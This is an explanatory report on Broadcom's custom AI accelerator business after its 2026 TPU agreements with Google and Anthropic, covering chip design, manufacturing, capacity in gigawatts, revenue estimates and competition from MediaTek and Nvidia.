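# Broadcom's custom AI chip business after the 2026 Google and Anthropic deals

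## How a custom AI chip is designed, made and sold

Broadcom is an American company that sells semiconductors and business software. It also designs AI chips with a few large AI developers, has contractors manufacture them, and sells them with the networking chips that link them. On 6 April 2026 it disclosed agreements with two of these developers. According to Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and will supply parts for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, will have access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU computing through Broadcom from 2027. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026).

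A TPU is an AI accelerator, a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), general-purpose chips sold to many buyers, mainly by Nvidia. Broadcom instead develops each accelerator with one customer, for that customer's workloads, and calls such a chip an XPU. The TPU, now in its eighth generation, is the XPU with the longest history.

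### Training, inference and the case for a custom chip

Accelerators are used for training and inference. To train a model, the developer runs vast amounts of text or other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips must constantly exchange results, so arithmetic speed and fast links between chips matter most. In inference, the finished model answers requests. A language model produces its answer one fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip must read the weights and a stored record of the conversation so far from memory. The size and speed of the memory therefore often limit inference performance.

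Google's eighth generation of TPUs, announced on 22 April 2026, has separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i). The heise article *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) lists the 8t at 12.6 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations a second, at low precision), with 216 gigabytes of main memory and 128 megabytes of fast memory on the chip itself. It lists the 8i at 10.1 petaflops, with 288 gigabytes of main memory and 384 megabytes on the chip. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, explained in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google sized the 8i's on-chip memory to hold the conversation record of reasoning models. Either chip can do both jobs, with some loss of efficiency.

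On an earnings call on 11 December 2025, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, argued for custom chips on the grounds that a developer with its own accelerator can put into hardware what a GPU user has to do in software (transcript published by VectorShift). His example was a chip that combines dense matrix multipliers with SparseCores, which Google's *Ironwood* (2025) describes as units for the very large lookup tables common in ranking and recommendation systems. Supply is another motive. Nvidia's GPUs had been scarce for some time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom’s stock falls despite another crushing earnings and revenue beat* (2025), and a developer with a second source of computing depends less on one seller's prices and delivery dates.

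It is harder to establish whether custom chips are cheaper to run, because most of the public claims come from people who sell them. In Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, attributed Anthropic's choice of TPUs to their price-performance. Vahdat said the 8i delivers 80% better performance per dollar than the previous TPU, but that figure doesn't compare it with GPUs. Anthropic's spending is probably better evidence. The company did not develop the TPU and was free to buy GPUs, yet by December 2025 it had ordered $21 billion worth of TPU systems from Broadcom, though those orders could partly reflect the shortage.

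The drawbacks are that a custom chip takes years to design, while GPUs keep improving, and that one buyer bears the fixed cost. Tan called switching from GPUs to TPUs "transactional" and developing one's own accelerator a long-term strategic decision. Only a developer that expects to fill whole data centres with its chip can spread the design cost over enough chips. Some developers may eventually want to do the full design themselves and pay others only for manufacturing, an arrangement the industry calls customer-owned tooling. Tan dismissed that prospect as overblown.

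### From architecture to delivery

The customer starts with the architecture, which covers the number and type of arithmetic units, the amount of memory, and how the chips connect to one another. Google's TPU engineers design it with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. They have to guess future needs well in advance because hardware takes much longer to develop than software. Vahdat recalled that Google anticipated the growth of inference several years before it announced the 8i.

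A chip designer gets such work by winning a competitive selection, known as a design win. Broadcom warned in its annual report for fiscal 2025 (*Form 10-K*) that a design win does not guarantee sales. The customer can delay or cancel, or turn to a competitor or to its own products, and Broadcom may then be unable to sell the chip to anyone else because it is custom.

The next step is physical design, in which engineers turn the customer's architecture from a logical description of circuits into a layout that places every transistor and wire on the silicon, within limits of speed, heat and power. Broadcom offers what it calls a platform for this, consisting of its own ready-made circuit designs, processor cores, and the means of combining them with the customer's logic and with memory. One of the most valuable of these designs is the SerDes (serializer/deserializer). Data moves in parallel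 over many wires inside a chip, but only a limited number of connections lead out of it. A SerDes combines the parallel data into a few extremely fast streams and separates them again at the other end. On Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, the links to neighbouring chips carry 1.2 terabytes a second, counting both directions. Broadcom also needs SerDes circuits for its network switches, so it can spread the cost of developing them over more products than a single AI developer could.

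The designers also have to settle memory and packaging at this stage, although assembly happens much later. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor and linked to it by a very wide connection. Each Ironwood chip has 192 gigabytes of HBM, six times as much as its predecessor. A full group of 9,216 chips, which Google calls a pod, has 1.77 petabytes, according to ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025). Advanced packaging mounts the processor and the memory stacks close together on one finely wired base. It has become harder as accelerators have grown from one piece of silicon to several. Tan told analysts in December 2025 that Broadcom was building a large plant in Singapore to do part of this work itself, for security of supply as well as cost.

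Once the design passes its checks, the team sends the finished files to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory uses the files to make masks, the stencils through which light prints the circuit onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. A mistake found after tape-out can require new masks and delay the chip by months, so engineers simulate the chip extensively beforehand.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then makes the wafers. Broadcom has a few factories that make products such as radio filters and lasers, but it relies on contractors for processors. TSMC produced about 95% of the wafers that Broadcom bought from contract manufacturers in fiscal 2025. Broadcom buys by purchase order and generally has no long-term capacity commitments from its manufacturers. TSMC also serves Broadcom's competitors and has raised its prices. In December 2025 Tan said that Broadcom kept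 seeking more capacity in TSMC's two most advanced processes, 3 and 2 nanometres, and had not yet run into a limit.

Contractors cut up the wafers, then package and test the chips. Broadcom names TSMC, Advanced Semiconductor Engineering, Foxconn, Amkor and Siliconware as contractors for this work. Testing removes the defective chips. A wafer costs the same however many good chips it produces, so a lower yield (the proportion that pass) raises the cost of each one. Volume delivery follows, and Tan put the time from order to shipment at six months to a year, depending on the product. Some customers receive only the chips and build the rest themselves, while Anthropic receives complete systems, with Broadcom responsible for the whole rack, including the many parts that other companies make.

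### Who is paid for what on the TPU

Under the long-standing arrangement for the TPU, Google designs the architecture itself and buys finished chips from Broadcom. Broadcom uses that money to pay TSMC for wafers, the memory makers for HBM, and contractors for assembly and testing. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) calls this the turnkey model. The market research firm estimates that Broadcom adds 15–20% to the price of the memory it buys for Google.

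On the December call, however, Broadcom's chief financial officer, Kirsten Spears, spoke of "passing through" the cost of memory, according to VectorShift's transcript. That may be compatible with a 20% markup, and the difference to Broadcom's margins is small. A 20% markup leaves a gross margin of about 17% on the memory, compared with about 68% for Broadcom's semiconductor business as a whole in that quarter. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $30 to make, its gross margin is 70%. Adding $50 of memory at cost raises the price to $150 but leaves the gross profit at $70, so the margin falls to 47%. Complete racks contain even more parts from other companies, which is why Spears expected gross profit to rise in dollars but fall as a percentage of sales.

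Google has begun to change this arrangement with help from MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. According to Counterpoint Research, Google designs the compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and buys the HBM itself, while MediaTek contributes the I/O die, which handles data moving in and out. The main aim is to avoid the markup on memory.

Published accounts disagree about how Broadcom and MediaTek divide the work on Google's recent TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* says MediaTek joined for the eighth generation, ending an exclusive role that Broadcom had held since 2015. Jon Peddie Research's *Ironwood chetyorka* says MediaTek already helped coordinate the manufacture of the seventh. Counterpoint Research assigns the 8t, the training chip, to MediaTek, while heise assigns it to Broadcom and says MediaTek is reportedly leading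 on the 8i. The accounts also differ on the manufacturing process. Tom's Hardware places both chips in TSMC's 3-nanometre family, while heise believes that at least the compute dies use 2 nanometres. In Google's announcement, Vahdat named no outside design partner. Public information is therefore not enough to work out Broadcom's share of the eighth generation or what it earns on each chip.

### Why the deals are in gigawatts

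A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In computing, it measures the electrical power that a deployment of chips is designed to draw. The industry uses this unit partly because electricity has become as hard to obtain as chips; Vahdat called power a binding constraint in today's data centres. The unit also suits contracts that run for years, because a buyer who reserves a site and a grid connection for 2028 knows how much power will be available but not yet how much each chip of that year will use.

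Google has published enough about Ironwood for a rough conversion into chips. A pod of 9,216 chips draws nearly 10 megawatts, by Google's figures:

- 10,000,000 watts ÷ 9,216 chips ≈ 1,085 watts per chip
- 1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 1,085 watts ≈ 920,000 chips per gigawatt
- 3.5 gigawatts × 920,000 ≈ 3.2 million chips

An earlier deal provides a check on the estimate of 920,000 chips per gigawatt. In October 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs and "well over a gigawatt" of capacity in 2026. At 1,085 watts each, a million chips would draw 1.09 gigawatts, so the estimate is of the right order of magnitude. "Well over a gigawatt" suggests a somewhat higher draw per chip, perhaps because the total includes cooling and other equipment outside the pod. In that case, 920,000 is on the high side.

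The estimate for the April agreement is even rougher because Anthropic is to receive next-generation TPUs. If each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment needed 1,500 watts, the same 3.5 gigawatts would power about 2.3 million chips. Newer chips also do more work per watt (Vahdat claimed up to twice as much for the eighth generation as for Ironwood), so a gigawatt in 2027 should support considerably more computing than a gigawatt in 2025, possibly with fewer chips.

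### Revenue, bookings, backlog and the fiscal year

Broadcom's reported AI semiconductor revenue covers sales of XPUs, the racks that contain them, and the switches, optical parts and other networking chips that go into AI data centres. Many of these networking chips are used alongside other companies' GPUs, so the figure is larger than Broadcom's custom-chip business. The figure excludes software, including that of VMware, the data-centre software company Broadcom bought in 2023. Broadcom records revenue when control of a product passes to the customer, which can be a year after a chip order is signed.

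Bookings are the new orders received in a period, and backlog is the total of orders not yet delivered. Bookings add to backlog, while deliveries and cancellations reduce it. When Tan announced an AI backlog of $73 billion in December 2025, for delivery over 18 months, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya took this to imply more than $50 billion in fiscal 2026. Spread evenly, the backlog would give about $49 billion a year. According to VectorShift's transcript, Tan replied that the figure was only a snapshot and that he expected further orders for the same 18 months. A little later he called it one way to look at minimum revenue. However, the backlog doesn't guarantee that minimum, because customers may delay or cancel orders, as Broadcom cautions in its annual report.

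Broadcom's fiscal year ends on the Sunday closest to 31 October. Fiscal 2025 ended on 2 November 2025 and fiscal 2026 on 1 November 2026, so a rack delivered in December 2026 counts towards fiscal 2027. Deliveries are usually stated in calendar years and revenue in fiscal years, which end about two months earlier.

### The business up to March 2026

For most of its history, Broadcom's custom accelerator business served mainly Google. Broadcom has worked on the TPU since 2015 or 2016, and for years Google used the chips for its own services and rented them out only through its cloud. Other developers then began to commission XPUs. By September 2025, Broadcom had three such customers and was courting four more, according to SiliconANGLE.

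By then AI was the fastest-growing part of the company. AI revenue rose 65% in fiscal 2025, to $20 billion of the company's $64 billion total. In the last quarter of that year it grew 74%, to $6.5 billion. Revenue from Broadcom's other semiconductors grew 2% that quarter, to $4.6 billion, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*.

Tan attributed about $20 billion of the $73 billion backlog in December 2025 to networking and other components, which leaves about $53 billion for XPUs. Anthropic had placed orders for $10 billion and then $11 billion. Tan also reported a first order of $1 billion from a fifth XPU customer, which he declined to name. In the quarter that ended on 1 February 2026, AI revenue was $8.4 billion, more than two-fifths of the company's sales. Broadcom (2025) had forecast $8.2 billion.

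Tan spoke of six customers on the 4 March 2026 call, where he also forecast AI chip revenue of more than $100 billion for 2027. TrendForce's *Broadcom Reportedly Eyes $100B AI Chip Revenue in 2027* (2026), drawing on press reports, lists them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and, with less certainty, Fujitsu and ByteDance. Unlike the others, Anthropic buys another company's chip, Google's TPU, though Broadcom still counts it as an XPU customer.

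## The long-term agreement with Google

### What Broadcom disclosed in April

Broadcom announced two contracts with Google in its notice of 6 April 2026. It will develop and supply future generations of Google's custom TPUs under a Long Term Agreement, and supply networking and other components for Google's next-generation AI racks "through up to 2031" under a Supply Assurance Agreement.

The sentence leaves some doubt about whether 2031 limits both contracts. The date follows the description of the rack components with no comma before it, so it most naturally applies to those components alone. Broadcom defined the TPU contract by chip generations and gave no number of years, so on this reading that contract has no published end date.

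Journalists disagreed about what the 2031 date covers. *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (Pattanaik, 2026) applied it only to the supply assurance contract, while Reuters and Converge Digest's *Broadcom Secures Long-Term Role in Google’s TPU Roadmap* (2026) applied it to both chips and components. Tan's later remarks give the broader reading some support. On earnings calls in June and September, he spoke of one long-term agreement covering both TPUs and AI networking, and contracts negotiated as a package may well end together. However, he gave no final year for either and looked no further ahead than Google's demand in 2028 and 2029.

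The narrower reading is safer, though the practical difference may be small. "Up to" makes 2031 the latest possible date, so even the rack contract could end sooner. Google announced Ironwood in 2025 and the eighth generation in 2026. At one generation a year, a contract covering five more would last until 2031 anyway, but Broadcom has not disclosed how many generations the contract covers.

Broadcom also left out the price, the volume and any promise that Google will buy only from Broadcom. It filed the notice under "Other Events", a heading US companies use for news they choose to report. The separate heading for major contracts outside the ordinary course of business would have required a short description of the terms. The published sentence places obligations only on Broadcom, which has to develop and supply, and does not state how much Google has to buy.

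### What Tan added in June and September

In June, Blayne Curtis, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, asked Tan whether the agreement committed Google to a fixed amount or to a share of its purchases. Tan called it a commitment that was "very substantial in dollars", according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. He added that Broadcom would like to win every design in the TPU programme, but that he fully expected "some diversity of sources" because Google's need for computing was growing so much.

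A commitment in dollars protects Broadcom's revenue if Google cuts its spending, but it doesn't protect Broadcom's share if that spending grows. Suppose Google had promised to spend $30 billion a year while its total budget for custom chips grew from $40 billion to $80 billion. Broadcom's share could fall from 75% to 38% without any breach of contract. If the budget shrank instead, Google would still owe Broadcom $30 billion. The actual sum and what it covers are secret. If it covers the memory that Broadcom buys for Google, then Google could meet the commitment with fewer chips when memory prices rise, and Broadcom earns much less on memory than on its own designs.

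Analysts at the investment bank Macquarie read Tan's answer as admitting that Broadcom was gradually losing part of its share of the TPU programme, according to TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026). This reading goes further than Tan's answer, which was about what he expected, but later news mostly supports it. In August, CFi.CN's *马威尔抢走谷歌AI芯片订单 博通股价重挫近4%* (2026) reported that Marvell, another American designer of custom chips, had won an order to develop an AI chip for Google. MediaTek was already working on the eighth TPU generation, so Marvell would be at least the third outside designer of Google's custom chips.

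In September, Tan said Broadcom planned to supply Google with "multi-tens of billions of dollars" worth of TPUs each year for several years, according to *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, Statementdog's transcript of the earnings call. Taken literally, that means at least $20 billion a year. This is a delivery plan, however, and Tan did not say how much of it Google is obliged to buy.

He argued that Google would stay more because of Broadcom's engineering than because of the contract. He cited Broadcom's SerDes circuits, chip-to-chip links, packaging, and experience in combining processors with memory. Above all, he said, Broadcom had consistently taken TPUs from definition to production faster than anyone else, without having to correct a design and send it to the factory again. Google's use of MediaTek suggests that it does not consider these advantages decisive for every chip.

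### The two chips of the eighth generation

Tan's September remarks also clarify who worked on which chip. He described the inference chip, the 8i, as Broadcom's and the training chip, the 8t, as MediaTek's, which matches Counterpoint Research's earlier account and contradicts heise's. Supply-chain reports often call the 8t Sunfish and the 8i Zebrafish, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*.

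The 8t can do about 25% more arithmetic per second than the 8i, but the 8i has more memory of both kinds and can read its main memory about 32% faster. The 8i is designed this way because memory is often the limit in inference.

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) explains that Google also connects the two chips differently. The 8t uses a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid in which the last chip of every row connects back to the first. Each chip exchanges data directly with its neighbours, which suits training, and up to 9,600 chips can work as one group. The drawback is that messages between distant chips take many steps. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, a message travels at most halfway round each ring, so the longest route has 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps.

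Routes of up to sixteen steps are a problem for mixture-of-experts models, which divide a neural network into many specialised parts and send each fragment of text to only a few of them. The parts sit on different chips, so any chip may have to exchange data with any other. Google therefore developed a layout called Boardfly for the 8i. Four chips share a board, eight boards form a group, and optical switches join up to 36 groups, for a maximum of 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. The longest route has seven steps. Google says this cuts delay by up to 50% for communication-heavy work.

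The 8t keeps the SparseCores of earlier TPUs. In the 8i, Google replaced them with a unit that combines the results of the chip's processor cores, a step repeated for each fragment of an answer. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, the unit makes this step up to five times faster within the chip.

On 9 November 2026 Google added two systems based on the same silicon. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) presented them as part of a business that now has nearly 100 TPU customers, some of whom install the chips in their own data centres. The 8i Max puts two 8i chips into one package, for AI agents that have to keep track of very long records. The 8tx is an 8t with a different host processor and the Boardfly network. Google is aiming it at governments and regulated companies that want to run models on confidential data. Running models is inference, so Google now offers MediaTek's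 silicon in the part of the market for which it designed Broadcom's chip.

### Does the 8i match Nvidia's Vera Rubin?

Tan said in September that the 8i's performance was comparable to, if not better than, that of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's current platform, which combines a processor called Vera with GPUs called Rubin. The published figures for single chips do not support his claim. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists the Rubin GPU at 50 petaflops of low-precision arithmetic for inference, with a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second. The last column below shows arithmetic divided by bandwidth, which is the number of operations a chip can perform for each byte it reads.

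| Chip | Peak arithmetic (petaflops) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | 12.6 | 6.5 | about 1,930 |
| TPU 8i | 10.1 | 8.6 | about 1,170 |
| TPU 8i Max | about 20.2 | about 17.2 | about 1,170 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 50 | 22 | about 2,270 |

The 8i has a fifth of Rubin's arithmetic speed and about two-fifths of its memory bandwidth. Its designers gave it a lot of bandwidth for the arithmetic it can do, which is often sensible for inference. But even on a task limited entirely by main-memory bandwidth, one Rubin GPU should be about two and a half times as fast as one 8i. The 8i Max has almost four-fifths of Rubin's bandwidth, but Google announced it two months after Tan spoke. Google has published no full specification for the Max, so the Tom's Hardware figures simply double those of the 8i.

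Comparing large groups of chips does little to strengthen Tan's case for the 8i. In April, Tom's Hardware judged single Nvidia GPUs to be faster but gave Google the advantage in whole-pod throughput, based on the 8t and its groups of 9,600 chips. A full 8i pod has 1,024 active chips, which add up to about 10.3 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). On paper, roughly 207 Rubin GPUs would match that.

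Tan may have meant performance per dollar, performance per watt, or speed on Google's own models, where the large on-chip memory and the shorter routes would help. His statement could be true in any of these senses, but he cited no benchmark and named no workload. Google compares the 8i with Ironwood. Until someone publishes results for both chips on the same models, Tan's statement is best treated as a supplier's opinion of its own product.

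### Did the 8i ship first?

Tan also said that Broadcom was already shipping the 8i to Google ahead of MediaTek's 8t, although work on the 8t had started earlier. He was arguing that such chips are hard to design and that newcomers fall behind.

Google's public statements neither confirm nor contradict this. In April, Vahdat promised that both chips would be generally available later in the year. In mid-November, Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed the 8t, the 8i and their two new variants as "Coming soon", and Ironwood was the newest TPU generally available. But Google can install chips for its own use months before it rents them out, so Broadcom could have been delivering the 8i since the summer.

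Tan is well placed to know when Broadcom's chips shipped, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. He has less direct knowledge of MediaTek's schedule and an obvious interest in making MediaTek look bad. Even if the chips shipped in the order he described, MediaTek was not necessarily slow, because Google may have wanted the inference chip first.

### Kuo's report of reduced orders

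According to Eastmoney's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026), Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, reported on 20 November 2026 that Google had cut its planned 2027 shipments of the 8i series by about 1 million units, or about 20%. He said most of the cut was to the more expensive 8i Max, and he expected Google to take more of MediaTek's 8t instead.

His explanation is mostly about how Google divides its computing power, and has little to do with the quality of either chip. Google has stressed in recent months that research on its most advanced models gets priority for computing power. Chips are scarce and data centres have limited electricity, so more capacity for training means less for inference. Because different companies design the two chips, Google also moves business between Broadcom and MediaTek when it changes the balance between training and inference.

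Kuo describes his method as an industry survey, which normally means asking companies in the supply chain about orders and production plans. An analyst can learn of a change this way months before it appears in company accounts, but can also mistake a delay for a cancellation, or a supplier's guess for a customer's decision. Eastmoney's report doesn't name the companies he asked, so outsiders can't check the figure, and it includes no comment from Google or Broadcom. Broadcom gave its 2027 forecast in September, before the survey.

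Kuo acknowledges that the size of the increase in the 8t is unsettled. If the 8t fully replaced the missing 8i chips, Google would be buying as much computing as before from a different mix of suppliers. It is also unclear whether Google has dropped the million units or postponed them to 2028. If those units are 8i Max packages, which contain two 8i chips each, they would hold up to two million chips, and Broadcom's loss would be correspondingly larger.

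If a million units are 20% of the series, Google had planned on about 5 million. A million units would be about 11% of the forecast for TPUs of all kinds reported in *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026). Google plans to make as many as 15 million AI chips by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026). These sources may count chips differently, but their figures suggest that Google's programme would still grow quickly after a cut of the size Kuo describes. Broadcom's deliveries to Google could rise in 2027 and still fall short of the earlier plan.

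### Google's share of Broadcom's AI revenue

Morgan Stanley estimates that Google will account for less than 40% of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027. Its analysts had argued in July that investors were too worried about MediaTek taking TPU orders, according to TechNews' *博通從史高摔 2 成 大摩：聯發科搶食 TPU 疑慮過頭* (2026).

Tan's September remarks allow a rough check on the 40%. He forecast AI revenue of about $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and expected Anthropic to overtake Google as Broadcom's largest XPU customer that year. XPUs made up 73% of AI revenue in the quarter he was reporting, and he expected networking to grow just as fast over the next few years, so the proportion should stay roughly the same. If Anthropic buys more than Google, Google's part must be less than half of the XPU total:

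- 73% of $115 billion ≈ $84 billion of XPU revenue
- half of $84 billion ≈ $42 billion, the most Google could spend on TPUs from Broadcom
- $42 billion ÷ $115 billion ≈ 37% of AI revenue

Google also buys networking chips from Broadcom, which would raise its share somewhat, but the other four XPU customers will take some of the $84 billion, which lowers it. Morgan Stanley's figure is therefore plausible. Tan's "multi-tens of billions" implies at least about $20 billion, or 17%.

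Within those limits, a one-fifth drop in Google's TPU purchases would cost Broadcom between $4 billion and $8 billion, or about 3–7% of the forecast for fiscal 2027. Kuo's cut could cost Broadcom more, partly because the 8i Max is the more expensive model. His 5 million units may also include chips for Anthropic. Tan expects Anthropic to deploy 5 gigawatts of the 8i in 2027, which would take about 3.3 million chips at an assumed 1,500 watts each. That would leave only 1.7 million for Google, so a cut of one million would be more than half of what Google had planned for itself. However, some of the loss would fall in November and December 2027, after the fiscal year ends.

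Broadcom may also be able to sell the capacity elsewhere. Tan said in September that demand exceeded the $115 billion forecast and that supply was limiting sales. Wafers and memory that Google no longer needs for the 8i could go into chips for other customers, provided that the manufacturers don't allocate them to MediaTek for the 8t. Anthropic also uses the 8i, so Broadcom would not need a different design to supply it.

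Google's share should fall further in 2028. Tan expected OpenAI to become the second-largest XPU customer that year, behind Anthropic, which puts Google third at best and therefore below a third of XPU revenue. If AI revenue is $230 billion and XPUs again make up 73% of it, Google's TPU purchases would be limited to about $56 billion, or 24% of AI revenue. Tan still expected the business with Google to grow in dollars. Broadcom once sold its custom accelerators mainly to Google, but with Google's share this much smaller, losing a TPU order would be less dangerous than it would have been two years earlier.

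### What the agreement guarantees

The agreement commits Broadcom to develop future TPUs for Google and to supply rack components for up to five years, at a time when chips are scarce. In return, according to Tan, Google has committed to spend a large sum. He has not disclosed the amount, the period over which Google must spend it, or what Google would owe if it spent less.

No public statement gives Broadcom a fixed share of the TPU programme, the design of any particular chip, or a minimum for any one year. A reduction like the one Kuo reports could therefore be allowed under the contract. If Google has several years to spend the agreed amount, it can buy less in 2027 and more later. The tens of billions a year that Tan described depend on whether Google keeps choosing Broadcom's designs and on how it divides its power and chips between training and inference.

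The time it takes to design a TPU is probably Broadcom's best protection against losing Google's business over the next few years. The two companies are already developing the chips meant for 2028 and 2029, and Google could not give that work to another company without risking a delay. This protection weakens with every generation for which Google has a second experienced designer, and MediaTek is gaining that experience by working on the 8t.

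## The agreement to supply Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic ordered $21 billion of Ironwood racks from Broadcom in two steps. During 2026 Broadcom described this business in gigawatts, and the figures kept rising:

| Broadcom's statement (2026) | Capacity for Anthropic | Period |
|---|---|---|
| March earnings call | more than 3 gigawatts | 2027 |
| April notice | about 3.5 gigawatts | from 2027 |
| June earnings call | more than 1 gigawatt | 2026 |
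| | another 5 gigawatts | from 2027 |
| September earnings call | 1 gigawatt of Ironwood | 2026 |
| | another 5 gigawatts, of TPU 8i | 2027 |
| | 10 gigawatts more | 2028 |

The September figures add up to 16 gigawatts by the end of 2028, but they are not equally certain. Broadcom was already delivering Ironwood to Anthropic in high volume in the quarter that ended in early August, according to Statementdog's transcript. Tan said he expected Anthropic to deploy the 5 gigawatts in 2027. He spoke of a "clear line of sight" to the 10 gigawatts in 2028, a phrase companies use for business they expect, whether or not the customer has signed a contract.

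The sources describe the first gigawatt differently. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* attributes the 2026 capacity to Anthropic's October 2025 agreement with Google Cloud, while Tan describes a gigawatt that Broadcom itself is deploying. These may be the same chips, or they may only partly overlap.

### Why 3.5 gigawatts became 5

In June, Tan said the agreement for 5 gigawatts was made in April, when Broadcom had announced about 3.5 gigawatts. The wording of the April notice probably explains the difference. Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes the 3.5 gigawatts that Anthropic will "access through Broadcom" as part of the "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU computing to which it had committed. The total commitment was therefore already larger than 3.5 gigawatts in April, and Google, the third company in the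 agreement, probably supplies the rest.

On the same day, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of capacity but gave no total. In June, Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* put the agreement at 5 gigawatts. If that is the total, Anthropic gets about 1.5 gigawatts from Google.

Anthropic's prospectus for its planned stock market listing includes a commitment of $125.2 billion for a five-year lease of TPU capacity, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story on KSL. Anthropic has blacked out the prices in the published contracts, but the financing for the first gigawatt gives some idea of the cost. Investors raised $35 billion for it, and Broadcom put its maximum exposure to the customer's lease payments at $29 billion.

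- $125.2 billion ÷ $35 billion per gigawatt ≈ 3.6 gigawatts
- $125.2 billion ÷ $29 billion per gigawatt ≈ 4.3 gigawatts

Both results are below 5 gigawatts, and newer chips should lower them further, since Tan expects the value of Broadcom's chips in each gigawatt to rise with every generation. The method is crude because it assumes that the lease covers only the capacity due from 2027 and ignores the racks' value after five years, but the lease fits 3.5 gigawatts better than 5.

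The other possibility is that Anthropic enlarged its order between April and June. Tan said on a call in June that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted far more capacity than Broadcom had expected six months earlier. But Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon asked on the same call whether the plan for 2027 had changed, and Tan answered that Broadcom would still ship about 10 gigawatts to all customers and that "nothing has changed", according to MarketBeat's transcript. An extra 1.5 gigawatts for Anthropic should have raised that total, unless it was due after 2027 or another customer had cut back.

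The schedule seems to have changed. In April and June, Broadcom said only that deliveries would begin in 2027, but by September Tan was saying that all 5 gigawatts would go into use in 2027.

The April notice most likely covered Broadcom's part of a 5-gigawatt agreement. The difference has little effect on how many chips Broadcom sells, because Broadcom supplies the 8i whichever way Anthropic gets it. It does affect whether Google or Anthropic owes the money, and Google can pay for 1.5 gigawatts of chips far more easily.

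### Getting TPUs through Broadcom or from Google Cloud

A customer of Google Cloud rents computing as a finished service. Google buys the chips, installs them in a data centre, supplies the electricity and keeps the machines running. When Anthropic gets TPUs through Broadcom, different companies do these jobs:

| | Through Broadcom | From Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Designers of the TPU 8i | Google and Broadcom | Google and Broadcom |
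| Seller of the chips | Broadcom | Broadcom, to Google |
| Owner of the racks | A company that investors set up for the purpose | Google |
| Building and electricity | Anthropic arranges them separately | Google provides them |
| What Anthropic pays | Rent for the racks, plus the cost of the site and power | A price for the whole service |

The middle column shows the ownership arrangement for the first gigawatt. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a special-purpose vehicle (a company created for a single transaction) buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, for data centres reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Google doesn't own these chips, but it designed them, so it presumably had to agree to the arrangement. Its earnings from them are not public.

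Anthropic rents almost everything else too. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some of its power contracts last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Anthropic will therefore still be paying for electricity when the leases on the first racks end, and will need new chips to use it. Broadcom would be an obvious supplier, though Anthropic also runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium accelerators.

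It is less clear who will operate the racks day to day. Anthropic said in April that the vast majority of the new capacity would be in the United States, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company also plans to set up its own data centres.

Leasing racks probably appeals to Anthropic mainly because of the control it provides. Google develops competing models and gives its own research priority when computing power is short, but it can't reassign racks that Anthropic leases from someone else. Anthropic may also avoid paying a cloud company's markup.

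In exchange, Anthropic has to match the chips with buildings and power itself. If a grid connection is late, a cloud provider has to deal with the idle chips it owns, whereas a company that leases its own racks could owe rent on machines it can't switch on, depending on when the lease begins.

### From whole racks to "only chips"

In December 2025, Broadcom still expected to sell Anthropic complete racks and to take responsibility for every part in them. On the March call, management instead told analysts that the business consisted only of chips and that gross margins would stay stable, according to VectorShift's summary. In June, Tan replied "No rack. It's all chips" when Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank asked whether the choice between racks and chips was now settled.

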